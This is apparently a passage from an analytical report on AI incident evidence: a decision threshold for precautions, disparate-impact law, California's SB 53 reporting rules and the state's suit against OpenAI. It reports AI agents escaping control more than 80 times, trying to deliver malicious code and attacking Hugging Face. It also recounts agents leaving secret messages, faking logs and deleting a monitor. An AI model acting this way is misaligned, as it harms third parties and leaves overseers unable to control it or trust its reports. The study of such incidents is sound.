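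Outside investigators have had only partial access so far. AISI had the transcripts of its own incident and gave a few Anthropic researchers unredacted copies. But Järviniemi and colleagues lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, and they call their evidence that the cause lay in training "relatively indirect". OpenAI let METR study 18 days of activity around the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

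People who sue over automated systems often have to show that they need access to a system before they can get it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe how claimants cannot show this without already having access. They found 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. A California court that refused relied partly on published validation studies. A New Jersey court that granted access pointed out that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies the court considered.

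A developer's report on its own model deserves similar caution, but an outsider may be able to check it without having all of the developer's access. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who cannot see a model's internals may learn as much from user logs, permission to query the model and enough computing power. This is useful for model forensics because rerunning a model with one feature changed has usually been more informative than using tools that examine its internals. But these reruns require the developer to keep the exact version of the model available, and companies regularly update or retire their models.

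### The threshold for acting

A developer does not need to believe that a harmful goal is more likely than not before taking a precaution. Let *p* be the probability that the model has a harmful goal, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *M* the harm from a miss, which is a failure to respond to a model that has the goal.

- Expected cost of responding: (1 − p) × F
- Expected cost of not responding: p × M

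Responding is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for taking a precaution is 10%. In the earlier invented example, a harmful act raised the probability of a harmful goal from 5% to 14%. That is enough to justify a precaution, even though a mistake is still about six times as likely. If the agent then left the monitor alone after reading a note about it, the probability would fall to about 3%, and the developer could drop the precaution.

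When the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives 50%, the civil standard. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer corresponds to weighting a wrongful conviction ten times as heavily as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of about 91%.

Each possible response has its own threshold. The costs in this table are again invented.

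| Response | False alarm | Miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval for destructive commands | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Withdraw the model | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Announce that a model already under restriction has a harmful goal | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A miss does little harm in the last row because the restrictions already prevent most of it. Precautions that are easy to apply therefore give investigators time to gather stronger evidence before they conclude that the model has a harmful goal.

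Judges make similar calculations when they decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), the Seventh Circuit used the same inequality. It compared the harm of wrongly refusing the order, multiplied by the probability that the plaintiff would win, with the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplied by the probability that the plaintiff would lose. The U.S. Supreme Court's test weighs similar factors without a formula.

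The main difficulty is estimating how bad a miss would be. If someone judges it a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and almost any suspicion would justify a response. But a threshold below the 5% that the evaluator started with means the developer should have taken the precaution before the incident. It gives no reason to treat this model differently from others with the same starting probability. The estimate should also include only harm that the response would prevent. A filter that a hostile agent can easily bypass prevents little harm, however terrible a miss would be.

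A precaution may also prevent mistakes. Suppose the approval rule causes 1 unit of harm in lost time but prevents 0.5 units on average by stopping accidental deletions. A false alarm then causes a net harm of only 0.5, and the threshold falls to about 5%. If the rule prevents more harm from accidents than it causes, the developer should adopt it regardless of the agent's goal.

### Sceptics and evaluators

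*If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that reasonable observers will start out sceptical that a model is misaligned, and that persuading them will take "a significant body of evidence". This is partly because many alarming behaviours have turned out to be innocent, and partly because people have sensationalised AI behaviour in the past, which makes true reports less credible.

Suppose a sceptic starts with a 1% probability that the model has a harmful goal, and an investigation produces findings that are each five times as likely under a harmful goal as under a mistake. If the findings are independent, one raises the probability to about 5%, two to 20%, and three to 56%. Two would justify the approval rule, but even three would not justify the announcement.

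Past sensational reports are a weaker reason to doubt that a model has a harmful goal than past incidents that turned out to have innocent explanations. Sensational reports are a reason to distrust what people say about models, but not to think that models seldom have harmful goals. A developer can partly overcome that distrust by letting outsiders rerun the incident.

The researchers say their argument is about what people will believe, not about when to act. They answer the objection that a company would never withdraw a profitable model by pointing to the many options short of withdrawal. A developer can accept a less useful model in return for closer monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. The researchers add that even a company racing to build AI has reason to respond, because a model that sabotages research slows the company's progress.

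In AISI's advice, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as "important evidence of alignment failures" even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 made such claims about real people, and OpenAI has reported signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that a model thought it was in a simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real could therefore still do a lot of damage.

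Evaluators who follow this advice can still consider what the model believes. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, but it wrote in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated. AISI counted the attacks as out of scope but excluded the model from its main analysis of the July incident because it so often suspected it was in a simulation.

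The two groups would probably classify some cases differently. The forensics researchers list Gemini 3.1 Pro's tendency to see tests as puzzles or harmless simulations among their benign explanations, while under AISI's advice the resulting behaviour would be important evidence of an alignment failure. AISI's use of "alignment failure" is broader because it covers a model that reasons badly about whether its victims are real, even if the model doesn't aim to harm anyone. AISI's approach is safer for choosing precautions. But to learn whether the model has a harmful goal, an evaluator still has to find out whether it would do the same thing if it were sure the victims were real.

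### Patterns of harm

One can also base defences on patterns of harm, without trying to establish intent. The people who do the most damage to a group often have no conscious plan to do so, and can justify each act to themselves. A group that defends itself only against proven malice will miss most of them. Mythos 5's biased reasoning suggests that the argument applies to some models too.

Patterns of past behaviour are a poor guide to rare and serious harm. A model with a harmful goal might behave well for a long time and act only when the stakes are high, so no pattern may appear before the first disaster. Intent also affects which defence will work. A filter can stop a careless agent and still fail against a hostile one.

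American law has used the pattern-based approach in some discrimination cases since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Before Title VII took effect, Duke Power employed Black workers at a North Carolina power station only in the lowest-paid department. It later let workers transfer out of that department if they had a high school diploma or passed two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule were doing the better jobs well.

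The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the workers anyway, without dissent, because the requirements excluded Black workers and Duke Power had not shown that those requirements measured ability to do the jobs. The Court wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation behind them.

In 1991 Congress wrote this theory, disparate impact, into Title VII. Once a plaintiff proves that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The burden of persuasion moves to the employer, unlike in the three-step test for intent. In return, the remedies are milder, since Title VII allows punitive damages only for intentional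 discrimination.

Federal agencies have enforced these rules much less since 2025. In April of that year, President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact. The order did not change the statute, and private plaintiffs and states can still sue. In July 2025, the lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after Massachusetts alleged that the company's AI was more likely to refuse loans to Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also faulted Earnest for failing to test its models for such effects.

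The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes that settlement and argues that claims about algorithms often cannot succeed without the disparate-impact doctrine. The organisation advocates for the doctrine, but one of its examples supports the point well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's screening system and was rejected every time. In 2024 a judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent, but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. The Leadership Conference adds that such claims give plaintiffs access to a company's records, which may contain evidence of intent they could not otherwise get.

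A developer could apply the same order of proof to a model, and nobody would have to prove what the model wanted. An evaluator would first show how often some feature of the model or its training leads to harm. The developer would then have to show that the feature was necessary, and the evaluator could propose a safer alternative. For example, Anthropic would have to show that training Mythos 5 without tasks that reward accepting failure increased its persistence enough to justify the extra recklessness.

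### What California requires developers to report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about their models while giving government bodies the power to check it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law as enacted, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

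- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
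- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category covers incidents in which nobody has yet been harmed, and it requires deception. If a coding agent deleted its monitor and said so in its report, the incident would probably not qualify, whatever the agent's goal. The law does not define "deceptive techniques", so it is unclear whether the model must intend to mislead anyone.

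Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the Hugging Face attack met this definition, which New York and Illinois also use. They point out that OpenAI's agents might have deceived their developer or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They consider the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. On August 10, a state emergency official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Some of the best evidence of deception became public only later that month, when METR published its findings, including that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

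Arnold and Llerena object that a law meant to produce information should not require the reporter to have that information first. They would still treat deception as enough to require a report, but would also require one for unexpected behaviour or failures of safety measures. The action threshold supports their view because a report takes little effort. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so even a low probability of a serious problem should be enough to require a report.

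### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the same attack on a different legal basis. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and it dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, and it wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation. None of the allegations has been proved yet.

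SB 53's last category depends on whether the model deceived its developer. The suit depends instead on what the developer knew and did, so California does not have to prove that the agents had a harmful goal or that OpenAI wanted the attack. Foreseeable harm was not enough to prove a discriminatory purpose in *Feeney*, but this suit does not require proof of purpose.

The state says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and also that the attack was "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture. Both can be true, since a company can foresee that some agent will break out without knowing which one or whom it will attack. A court may still have to decide how specific that foresight must be. The alleged earlier escapes are the strongest part of the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable, because they would have warned OpenAI about the weakness that the agents later used.

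The parties also disagree over access to evidence. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of the rest. California can ask a court to order OpenAI to produce those records, whereas METR had to accept the limits OpenAI set.
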